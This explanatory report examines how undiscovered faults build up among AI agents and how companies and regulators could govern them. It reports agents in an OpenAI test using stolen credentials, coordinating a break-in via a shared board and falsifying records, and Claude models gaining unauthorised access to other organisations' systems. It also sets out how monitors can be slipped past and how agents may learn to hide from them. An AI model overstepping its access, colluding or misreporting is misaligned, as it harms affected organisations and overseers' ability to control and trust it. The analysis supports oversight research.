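If the claim is right, much of the danger was visible in individual traces. When an agent uses a stranger's credentials, its own trace shows this, even if another agent found the credentials. Monitoring each agent separately might therefore have been enough to detect the danger, which makes the incident weaker evidence for population-level monitoring than its size suggests.

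Raising the alarm does not necessarily stop the group, however. Suppose that auto-review blocks 90 per cent of dangerous actions, that its mistakes are independent, and that 20 agents each try one such action. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. One success can be enough when agents share a board. In July, a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in, and hundreds of other agents followed.

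The same arithmetic helps the defender if one alarm stops the whole test. A much worse monitor, which catches only 10 per cent of dangerous actions, would still have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 20. So the result depends less on the monitor's accuracy than on whether a flag blocks one action or leads someone to look at all the agents. The staff who responded to the alert on 27 June let the test continue.

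Several agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Such an agent would have looked faulty to a person who read only its trace, because the reason for its behaviour was on the message board.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also extended its monitoring to all such training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In the new system, detectors that use little compute read a model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the agent's actions and reasoning.

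OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the board reached 53 agents after three hours and led to the break-in after more than two days. But that hour doesn't include the time the monitor takes to notice a problem.

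The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem. These will cover unauthorised coordination between agents, the warning sign that staff saw but underestimated in June.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

News reports often called the agents "rogue", as Forlini's headline does. Techdirt objects that the word unhelpfully anthropomorphizes the agents, and that it makes good headlines but is likely to obscure important issues.

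"Rogue" is accurate if it means only that the agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, but the evidence that they had turned against OpenAI is much weaker. Most of what they did was aimed at passing a test that OpenAI had set, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. The word can also draw attention away from OpenAI's decisions to give the agents impossible tasks and a shared service, and to let the test continue after the June alert.

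The agents helped one another, which complicates this defence. Some worked on discoveries that could help only other agents, and OpenAI itself says that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks. The idea that each agent was just trying too hard to pass its test does not explain this behaviour. Training that rewarded teamwork might explain it, even if the agents shared no hostile aim.

OpenAI calls the events a rare combination of circumstances and a "warning shot" for the world. The combination does seem rare, since few customers will give thousands of agents impossible hacking tasks and days to work on them. But agents had been improvising message boards for two months before July, so that behaviour did not depend on this test.

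## How undiscovered faults build up

OpenAI's agents improvised message boards for about two months before some of them used one to organise a break-in. Other companies that run agents probably also have faults that nobody responsible has noticed. Whether such faults accumulate is hard to test without a defined measure. The simplest candidate is the number of such unnoticed faults that exist at a given moment.

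### Counting faults that nobody has found

A fault, in this sense, is anything in a system of agents that is likely to cause harm until somebody corrects it, such as a false entry in a shared file or a permission that an agent no longer needs. Suppose faults arise at a steady average rate λ, and somebody responsible discovers each one after an average time T. The number of undiscovered faults is then

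N = λT

The number of undiscovered faults, N, is the rate of new faults multiplied by the average time to discovery. With two new faults a week and 26 weeks to discovery, N is 52. If discovery takes only two weeks, N is 4, even though the agents make just as many mistakes. This is Little's law from queueing theory. Similarly, if two customers enter a shop each minute and stay for ten minutes on average, about 20 are inside at any time.

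A large N doesn't by itself mean that faults are accumulating. If a company started with no faults, introduced two a week and discovered each one after exactly 26 weeks, N would rise for half a year and then stay at 52, which is bad but stable. For N to keep growing, either λ or T has to keep growing.

N also excludes faults that somebody has found but not fixed. Staff at OpenAI saw agents using message boards in May and June 2026, so N no longer included the boards when they contributed to the attack in July.

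### When the number keeps growing

The rate λ usually grows with the number of agents. If 200 agents produce two faults a week, 400 similar agents should produce about four, and N doubles to 104 unless discovery gets faster. The total number of faults rises, but each agent is no riskier than before.

The number of faults that arise between agents could grow faster than the number of agents. Two hundred agents form 19,900 possible pairs, and 400 form 79,800. If every pair were equally likely to produce a fault, doubling the agents would roughly quadruple N, to just over 200. Most agents deal with only a few others, so the real increase is probably smaller.

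Faults go undiscovered for longer when the people who look for them can't keep up. If reviewers can find at most three faults a week and four arise, the number of undiscovered faults rises by at least one a week and never levels off. A company could cause this just by adding agents without adding reviewers.

Some faults may also never be discovered, perhaps because the harm falls on customers who don't notice it. If one fault in ten is like this and two new faults appear each week, the discoverable ones level off at about 47, but the others increase by about ten a year and reach 52 after five years. They disappear only if the company happens to replace the file, agent or system that contains them.

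### Weighting the count by severity

Counting faults gives a misspelt name the same weight as an exposed bank account. A more useful measure here is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequence, one of four common meanings of "risk" that Kasirzadeh (2024) lists in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents produce two kinds of fault. Some are mistakes in meeting notes, which each cost about $10 a week in wasted time. Others are payment permissions that agents no longer need, which each have a 0.1 per cent chance per week of leading to a $500,000 theft, an expected loss of $500 a week.

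| | Mistakes in notes | Unneeded permissions |
|---|---|---|
| New faults per week | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Average weeks to discovery | 2 | 52 |
| Undiscovered faults | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Expected loss per week | $38 | $2,600 |

Finding mistakes in notes twice as fast would cut the total number of undiscovered faults by about a fifth, but the expected loss by less than 1 per cent. Finding unneeded permissions twice as fast would cut the expected loss nearly in half. A company that reported only the number of faults could therefore claim good progress while hardly reducing its risk.

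### What makes a fault last

How long a fault goes undiscovered depends partly on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that errors in software usually surface quickly because a program can check the output. Legal work needs a qualified person to check it. A long-term plan has no right answer to compare it with, and an early error in the plan compounds with every later step.

How a fault builds up also depends on where it is stored. A wrong answer in a chat often disappears when the chat ends, but if the agent saves it to memory, the agent may read it again in every later session. This helped the false contact list in the AI Village survive corrections.

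An agent's mistake can remain in files and code after the agent stops running. For example, a coding agent might write a function that converts dollars to euros using a rate fixed on the day it was written. The function passes its tests, and other agents start using it for invoices. The error is tiny at first and grows as the real exchange rate moves away from the fixed one, but nothing crashes, so no one has an obvious reason to check. Many tools could contain mistakes like this, since most new public MCP servers now show signs that AI coding agents were used to build them.

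Unneeded permissions are even harder to notice. An agent that needed access to a payroll system for one afternoon can keep it for years without causing an error message, and the first sign of trouble may be a theft. Few organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents, which suggests that many leave old permissions in place.

Some faults are hard to remove even after somebody finds them, because other agents have come to depend on them. Suppose a glove supplier's catalogue has grouped latex and nitrile gloves as equivalents for two years. By then, the supplier's returns agent, its pricing agent and several customers' agents may all rely on the grouping. Correcting it would break their work, so the supplier might add an exception for one clinic and otherwise keep the grouping. Economists call this kind of situation lock-in. Each new agent that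 adopts the grouping makes it harder to change.

The AI Village shows that a false belief can persist in a live deployment. Faults in code, permissions and conventions can persist in ways familiar from ordinary software, but any estimate of how long they typically last among agents is an inference.

### When faults fail together

Two companies can have the same number of faults and the same expected loss but face very different dangers. Suppose each has 52 undiscovered faults, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a problem in a given week. Both should expect about one problem every two weeks.

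At the first company, the faults are independent. The chance that ten or more cause trouble in the same week is about one in ten billion, so its staff can deal with problems as they arise. At the second company, every fault comes from the same weakness in a model that all its agents use, and a certain kind of input triggers them all. Nothing happens for about two years on average, and then all 52 fail at once. During the quiet period, the company might come to believe that its agents are reliable.

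In experiments, models from different suppliers have also shared many errors, so several companies could fail together. But a common model can help with repairs, because its developer can sometimes correct the weakness for every customer with one update.

Kasirzadeh's main argument is also relevant to joint failures. She contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

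Under her distinction, faults accumulate in this stronger sense only if N rises and the existing faults make later ones harder to recover from. An insurer whose agents make a growing number of small mistakes faces only rising costs. If it has also dismissed everyone who could process claims by hand, a failure that would once have slowed payments for a week could stop them for months.

No evidence shows that faults between agents are bringing any society close to such a collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves finding the critical thresholds to other work, so her paper offers no way to measure how close a society is to one.

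### Who pays for slow discovery

Companies may tolerate long discovery times because other people bear much of the cost. Suppose undiscovered faults in a shop's refund agent cost $4,000 a week, of which $800 falls on the shop and the rest on customers who receive too little. Better review would cost $1,000 a week and halve the discovery time, which would cut these losses by $2,000 a week. The shop's share of that saving would be only $400, so a shop that considers only its own accounts would not pay for the review.

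*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between exposure and responsibility in a survey of 272 experts. The experts rated AI users and other people affected by its decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert contrasted a bank that uses a biased system with the applicant who doesn't get a loan.

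Saeri and colleagues argue that developers have too little incentive to be careful, because caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage while its benefits go to society at large. Their argument is about developers, but it seems to apply to companies that run agents too. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, says that air passengers and patients are in a similar position but are protected by strict standards, enforcement and liability. It describes comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

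Developers also bear some of the risk, through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations, and the experts rated them as moderately to highly vulnerable. A shop that underpays refunds will also lose customers if they notice. It has the least incentive to fix faults that customers can't detect, and those are likely to last longest anyway.

### Near misses and incident databases

A company that catches a fault before it causes harm usually has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose a warehouse worker notices latex gloves in a nitrile order and swaps them. The supplier corrects its catalogue, which lowers its own λ a little, but other suppliers whose agents make the same mistake don't hear about it.

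This secrecy can delay fixes. If 50 suppliers have the same fault and each would take 26 weeks on average to find it, independently and with a constant chance each week, the first discovery comes after about half a week on average (26/50). If that supplier warned the others, most could fix the fault within days instead of months. But publishing a near miss could embarrass the supplier and show attackers where to look. Warnings can even fail to spread within a company, as they did at OpenAI before the July attack.

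Public incident databases can't replace monitoring, because they mainly record harms that have become public. They omit near misses that companies keep private and faults that nobody has found.

A reader could learn little about N from even a complete list of discoveries. When N is steady, a company discovers faults at the same rate as they arise. If λ is two a week, a company with a steady 52 undiscovered faults and one with a steady 4 would each report two discoveries a week. If reviewers at the first company became slower, it would report fewer faults for a while as its undiscovered faults increased, and the drop would look like an improvement.

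Recording when each fault began and when it was found would help, but those dates can mislead. If a company has run agents for only 26 weeks, every fault it has found took less than 26 weeks to discover. The average discovery time for those faults could be three weeks even if half of all the faults will go undiscovered for years.

A better approach is to have two reviewers search the same records separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and six are on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second's 15, or 40 per cent, so the first reviewer's 20 faults are probably about 40 per cent of the total. The estimated total is therefore 50, of which the two together have found 29. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, as two monitors running on one model might.

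### The case against accumulation

Most faults may disappear before anyone needs to find them. A subagent often runs for only a few minutes, and its mistakes can vanish with its working context. If two new faults appear each week, and 90 per cent last one day while the rest last 26 weeks, the average number of undiscovered faults present at once (N) is about 5.5. It would be 52 if every fault lasted 26 weeks.

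This is a strong argument against assuming that all faults accumulate. The remaining danger lies in the long-lasting tenth, which makes up about 95 per cent of the faults present at any time. Inspecting a random sample of new faults would correctly suggest that nearly all are temporary, but would reveal little about the ones that remain.

Many errors are also small, or other agents correct them. In experiments with self-spreading texts, agents that had received a warning sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the text. On Moltbook, one forum-promotion campaign soon faded when seven accounts stopped posting. The Moltbook case is some of the best evidence against faults building up, because it comes from a live site with few safeguards. But it concerns posts that compete for attention, and a fault such as an unneeded permission can remain in place without attracting any.

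Companies can limit the damage from undiscovered faults by restricting what each agent can do. If a refund agent can pay out at most $100 per customer and can't change its own instructions, even a serious fault will usually cost little. These restrictions make each fault less severe but don't change λ or T. They work less well when several agents combine their abilities, or when thousands of small errors add up instead of canceling out.

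Better models may also make fewer mistakes. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and Anthropic's newer models were much better at ending conflicts between agents. But λ depends on the amount of work as well as the error rate. If agents make half as many mistakes per task and do three times as many tasks, λ rises by half. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would increase T. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor suggests this, although the institute didn't measure discovery times.

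The known discovery times are fairly short. Agents in the AI Village spent four days searching for the false list, and OpenAI learned of its agents' attack nine days after it began. These cases are known only because somebody discovered them, and a fault that lasts for five years can't yet be among them, so they don't show that serious faults come to light quickly.

Evidence that organisations overlook things for longer comes mostly from surveys. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, for example, most organisations had recently found an agent or workflow they hadn't known about. An unknown agent may work perfectly well, so this is stronger evidence of a lack of oversight than of a build-up of faults. None of this evidence gives λ and T for a population of live agents, so we can't tell from it whether N is rising.

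Undiscovered faults seem most likely to build up when they are long-lasting and the company adds agents faster than reviewers. They probably don't build up among short-lived agents with narrow permissions. The proportion of each kind of deployment is unknown and could differ a lot between companies.

### How experts rank multi-agent risks

Without measurements, expert opinion is one of the few ways to compare these risks with others. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

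For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. 109 experts said they knew about multi-agent risks, a category that covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures, new security weaknesses and a lack of shared information and trust.

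Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. Nor were they among the five that experts named most often when asked to choose up to three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks topped that list, with 26.8 per cent.

The experts still didn't consider multi-agent risks minor. Even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5 per cent for all 24 risks. It was above 10 per cent for only five, which didn't include multi-agent risks, so the estimate for those lies between 5 and 10 per cent.

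That number is surprising for a risk outside the top group and deserves some scepticism. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. Some volunteered for the survey, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and describe their figures as a summary of beliefs. The top five severity scores also differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so small changes in the ratings could reorder them.

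The ranking could also understate how much interactions between agents matter. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. If agents spread a cyberattack among themselves, an expert might reasonably count the harm under cyberattacks. Another expert feared that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they could not switch them off to find out what had gone wrong, which is a form of lock-in.

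The survey took place before Moltbook opened and before the July 2026 attack, so experts might answer differently now. It is also a poor test of whether faults accumulate. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual change doing so, which could have lowered the scores of slow-building risks.

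## What would close the gaps, and who could do it

Someone can fix a fault between agents only if they have the authority to change the agents, the channel they use or the rules they follow. Inside one company, a manager can change all of these. On a marketplace, the participants have to agree, and on the open web, nobody may have that authority. Most of the remedies come from ordinary computer security, so the difficulty is usually finding someone who can apply them.

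### What one organisation can do alone

A company can't log or stop an agent it doesn't know it has, so it needs an inventory that lists each agent, the tools it can use and the employee responsible for it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier. They also recommend that companies register agents in their existing access systems, as they do employees, and not let agents use a person's credentials.

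| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | In use, often incomplete | Misses agents that staff install themselves |
| Identity and named owner | In use, with mature technology | The owner may not know what the agent is doing |
| Logged handoffs | In use | Shows the words but not how the recipient took them |
| Narrower permissions at each delegation | Recommended, with adoption unmeasured | Agents can still combine their abilities |
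| Shutdown that reaches subagents | Recommended, with adoption unmeasured | Needs a record of every subagent |
| Spending and rate limits | In use | Many small losses can stay under the limit |

Some of these measures already have commercial backing. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires logging the whole chain of agents' actions. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within preset limits, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers.

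Narrowing permissions means that an agent passes on only the authority a subagent needs. Suppose the dental clinic's purchasing agent may spend $5,000 a month. It starts a subagent to buy gloves and allows it to spend $300 with one supplier within one hour. If a planted instruction takes over the subagent, the clinic can lose at most $300. The payment system also has to subtract every delegated amount from the purchasing agent's remaining budget. Otherwise, the agent could give $300 to each of 20 subagents, and together they could spend $6,000.

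The payment system also has to check the agent's authority at the moment of each purchase. In the hypothetical case where a buyer lowered an agent's limit during a negotiation, a fresh check before closing would have stopped the deal.

To shut down a subagent, the agent that started it passes down the stop signal. An expiry time is a useful backup, because an orphaned subagent with a one-hour limit stops within the hour even if the signal never arrives. But it may also kill a legitimate job halfway through, which tempts people to set long limits.

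Written instructions are a weaker control. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents summarising meetings between several people were explicitly told to protect private information, but leaked it about 40 per cent of the time. They suggest that agents handle placeholders, such as "customer 17's date of birth", instead of the real data. A separate program would then fill in the real value only for recipients with permission to see it.

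Companies can also limit how much work reaches each reviewer. If one reviewer can properly judge 240 requests a day and the agents send 1,000, the system should hold back the other 760 until the company adds reviewers or slows its agents. This is expensive, but the company can see the expense, which is hidden when reviewers rush their approvals.

Few published studies have tested these controls on groups of live agents. The better test results are for changes to how agents work together, such as blocking checkout until an agent has read its messages.

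### Shared identity and signed records

When two companies' agents deal with each other, each company needs a way to check who is behind the other agent. Payment networks have made the most progress on this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase, but it doesn't cover what the agents said before the purchase.

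To recover that earlier exchange, Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the log of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system connect the logs. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. For the clinic's glove order, it could work like this:

1. **Registration.** Before trading, the clinic and the supplier each prove their identity to the marketplace. Each registers a public key, which others can use to check its signatures, and the identifiers of its agents.
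2. **The order.** The clinic's agent sends its order with a shared order number. The clinic logs the message as sent and the supplier logs it as received. Both logs include the message's hash, or fingerprint.
3. **Later steps.** Each company logs what its own agents do next. Every entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry would change every hash that follows.
4. **Signing.** When the order closes, each company signs the final hash in its log and sends it to the marketplace. The marketplace stores the signed hash and the time, without seeing the log.
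5. **Checking.** After the latex gloves arrive, both companies give their logs to an investigator. She recalculates the hashes and compares them with the marketplace's copies. If they match, neither company has altered its log since signing.
6. **Joining.** The order message has the same hash in both logs, so she can connect them there. She can then read from the manager's request through to the subagent's reservation of latex.

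The clinic could keep the dentist's allergy private by giving the investigator only the hash of the entry that mentions it. The investigator would know that the clinic had withheld an entry and could decide whether she needed it.

A signature shows that a company committed to a record but, as Reid and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened. The supplier could have logged a reservation of nitrile gloves from the start and signed that false entry. All the hashes would match, and only checking the warehouse's stock or the gloves would expose the false entry. In the July 2026 incident, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their records, and an automatic system would have signed those too.

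A signature also doesn't show that the log is complete. If the sales agent gave its instruction through a channel that nobody logged, the investigator would find a valid log with the decisive step missing. If the two companies recorded different hashes for the order, she would know that at least one record was wrong but not which. A receipt signed by the supplier when the order arrived would help her tell. A thief who stole the supplier's key could also sign in its name.

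Even perfect records wouldn't settle what "equivalent" meant. For that, Reid and colleagues suggest that participants agree on definitions, and that both agents state the terms in a structured form before they commit. If the supplier's agent had been required to confirm "nitrile only" or "any medium examination glove", the clinic's software could have caught the difference before the order went through. Structured terms would probably prevent more wrong deliveries than signed logs, which mainly help afterwards.

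Signatures and hashes are long-established technology, but using them to join agents' logs across companies is still a proposal.

### Testing, warning and pausing as a group

A marketplace could also require companies to test their agents together before they trade. Reid and colleagues say that several projects are developing shared testing environments. The work grows quickly with membership. Twenty companies form 190 pairs, so testing them all at 50 runs per pair takes 9,500 runs, and 950 of those need repeating each time one company changes its agent. A company can test against imitation counterparties with less work, but the results depend on how well it guesses what the real ones are like.

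A less expensive step is for companies to share reports of incidents. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customers' data. The trial concerned fraud, not failures between agents, but it shows that competitors will share warnings if they can keep the underlying records private.

Companies also need some legal protection, because reporting a fault may give evidence to people who want to sue them. In the United States, liability protections that support voluntary sharing of security vulnerabilities were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress acted, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), calls for mandatory incident reporting instead. Mandatory reporting would cover companies that prefer to stay silent,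 but only for faults they have noticed.

Population-level monitoring could find some of the other problems. A marketplace could watch for prices that move together or for thousands of buyers' agents switching sellers at once, and automatically pause trading when it detects either. Stock exchanges already use such pauses, called circuit breakers, but they are mostly a proposal for agents on ordinary marketplaces.

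Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some of the thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. This is a sensible guard against manipulation, but a seller that loses a day's trade to a secret rule can't check whether the marketplace applied it fairly. An independent auditor with access to the thresholds would be a reasonable compromise.

A marketplace can also ban an agent. The AI Village banned o3 after it had spread false information for months. A ban is a remedy, but it comes after the harm and applies to only one platform.

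### Where nobody is in charge

On the open web, an organisation can still decide what its own agent can do. Since any counterparty might be hostile, the safest choice is a narrow agent that answers standard questions and cannot do anything expensive.

Agents are poor at detecting hostility on their own. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of games, though the game is roughly balanced when competent people play it. In another study, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

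An identity system would give agents more than their own judgement to rely on when working out whom they are dealing with. Technical standards for portable digital credentials already exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates for encrypted connections. They suggest that a government-funded standards body could do the same for agents, but say that none has taken on the job.

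Cancelling a credential is also hard when no central authority can notify everyone who might check it. Current systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly. If credentials last a day, a thief can use a stolen one for at most a day, but an agent that runs for three months must renew its credential about 90 times.

Registries help agents find tools and one another. Agents in the AI Village have already registered themselves on at least two. A registry can remove a dangerous tool if someone vets the entries and agents are notified of the removal.

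Tool publishers could also sign each release, as Reid and colleagues propose, so that an agent can check where a tool came from before using it. Signing would stop an impostor from passing off a tampered copy, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest publisher from signing a harmful tool. An honest tool can also return a web page with a planted instruction, so agents need to treat a signed tool's output as untrusted.

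Reputation systems are easier to cheat when one party can pretend to be many, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose a dishonest seller has 10 good ratings and 40 bad ones, so 20 per cent are good. If it creates 400 false identities and each leaves a good rating, 410 of its 450 ratings, or 91 per cent, are good. If the system could link all 400 identities to one owner and count their ratings as one, the score would be 11 out of 51, or about 22 per cent.

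A reputation system therefore depends on the missing identity system. It must also handle language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising others' reports. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues found no deployed system that handled both problems. Project NANDA at MIT is developing a registry with reputation scores run by many institutions.

### What the controls cost

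Storage is probably the smallest cost. For the company whose 200 agents send 100,000 messages a day, storing each message with its full context would take 40 gigabytes a day, or 14.6 terabytes a year, assuming 400 kilobytes per message. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year of records would cost about $290 a month. One reviewer's salary would be far higher, and the cost of a breach might be too, since the archive would contain everything the agents had handled.

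Delay costs more, and it is worth paying for only on some transactions. Suppose a cooling-off period costs $2 per order because the seller has to hold stock. One order in 5,000 is unauthorised, the buyer loses its full value, and the delay lets somebody catch half of these. For an order worth V dollars, the expected saving is

0.5 × V / 5,000

This exceeds $2 only when V is above $20,000, so a cooling-off period would be wasteful for every box of gloves but could easily pay for itself on a large equipment purchase.

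The loss of confidentiality is harder to put a price on. Shared logs expose companies' secrets to one another, and they give a marketplace information it could use against its own sellers. Sharing only hashes or patterns reduces this problem, but investigators may still need the full text.

The danger for consumers is surveillance. If every agent carries a credential tied to a verified person, whoever runs the identity system may be able to track that person's activity from shop to shop. Reid and colleagues favour credentials that prove a single fact, such as that the person has enough money, without revealing their bank balance. A registry could also keep names sealed unless a court orders their release. People would have to trust the registry, and their anonymity would depend on the courts of the country where it was based.

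Monitoring can also make its own evidence less reliable. If developers reward agents during training for passing a monitor's checks, agents may learn to hide what they are doing. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training, which means giving up an easy way to make agents appear safer.

Shared systems can also leave companies dependent on one supplier. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different identity schemes, agents that a company builds on one may be unable to interact with agents on another. No institution has clear responsibility for making the schemes work together. Dominant platforms might like this arrangement, because an identity check can keep out rivals' agents as well as dangerous ones.

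### Rules and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to examine interactions between agents. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or deploy them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. Where relevant, this monitoring must include an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems, whoever owns them.

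These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, but the clinic's glove-buying agent would not. The screening agent's provider might therefore have to study what happens when applicants' own agents answer its questions. The Act doesn't give the provider a right to see those agents' logs, so the analysis would usually cover only one side of the exchange.

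Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for rules on AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the quality management standard had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

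The United States has no equivalent law, but several members of Congress have proposed narrower ones:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, would require machine-readable inventories of agents, tamper-proof logs and a way to connect agents to their developers and vendors, according to The AI Report. Logs in a common form would make it easier to join two companies' records.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). This helps with a developer's own agents but doesn't connect records across owners.
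- Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would let people choose an agent to act for them online. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to provide an interface for these agents.

Warner's draft deals most directly with agents that have different owners, though its drafters are mainly concerned about platforms that favour their own agents. It would probably increase contact between agents, but it could also make that contact easier to monitor, because an agent that arrives through a dedicated interface doesn't have to pass as a person using a browser.

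The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work in early 2026 on how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to agents. Its standards are normally voluntary, so they would help two companies identify each other's agents only if both adopted them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would make some NIST security standards for agents compulsory.

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit agents' powers in advance, keep people accountable and put technical controls in place. This is sound advice for a company's own agents, but the framework can't oblige a counterparty to follow it.

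CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency and cyber agencies from the other countries in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The guidance tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish, an AI agent company. It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

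Many companies already use agents for riskier work than that. According to Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the guidance is aimed at important systems in government and critical infrastructure, but Forrester expects others to adopt it. Each organisation applies it only to its own agents, so a counterparty's agents are covered only if the counterparty follows it too.

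OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes cascading failures and insecure communication between agents, both of which can cross company boundaries. Reid and colleagues add that OWASP's work on agents treats differences in meaning as something an attacker could exploit. The list has no legal force, but buyers can make it binding on their suppliers by writing it into contracts.

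### Extend, build or ban

One response is to manage agents as companies already manage other risky software. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) advises businesses to limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and prepare to recover from them. It describes several incidents in mid-2026 in which AI models got out of test environments or into outside companies' systems. In several cases, the model had exploited an unintended opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. A security team can close such openings without waiting for an international identity system.

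OpenAI's July 2026 incident supports this approach too, because much of the danger was visible in individual agents' traces. But ordinary practice is often slow to find faults. TechTarget reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and that one went undetected for months. Better management by Anthropic, or a faster way for the affected organisation to compare records with Anthropic, might have brought it to light sooner.

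Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that companies can't solve the problem separately. They imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats will turn back next time. Similarly, a well-behaved agent may lose business to one that ignores the rules. They therefore want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the behaviour of individual models.

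In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Lazar, Chan and colleagues (2025) called for external systems to shape how agents deal with institutions and with each other. In a research plan for ARIA, a British government funding agency, Obadia (2026) says such dealings could make it much cheaper for people to find partners, negotiate with them and check that they keep their promises.

The fishing example is persuasive where nobody can identify the ten boats. Where marketplace operators can identify sellers, fines and exclusion can already change sellers' incentives, so the case for new infrastructure is strongest on the open web. It is also hardest to build there, because nobody can compel agents to join and the worst ones have the least reason to. Still, a voluntary scheme could be useful if enough honest companies refused to trade with agents outside it.

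In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) would outlaw large swarms of agents. He argues that agents need human oversight and that people can oversee only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into shared resources and treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for governing them. The DeepMind researchers hope that agents can monitor one another but acknowledge that nobody has worked out how, and Davenport thinks people will have to do the monitoring.

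Nobody can follow thousands of agents, and a ban on large groups of them wouldn't rely on imperfect monitors. It would probably have ruled out OpenAI's July test, in which about 1,200 agents ended up sharing a message board. But the number of agents is a poor measure of how much people can oversee. If ten agents each send 500 messages a day, reading all 5,000 at two minutes each would take about 21 people. If a hundred agents each send one message a day, reading them would take less than half of one person's time.

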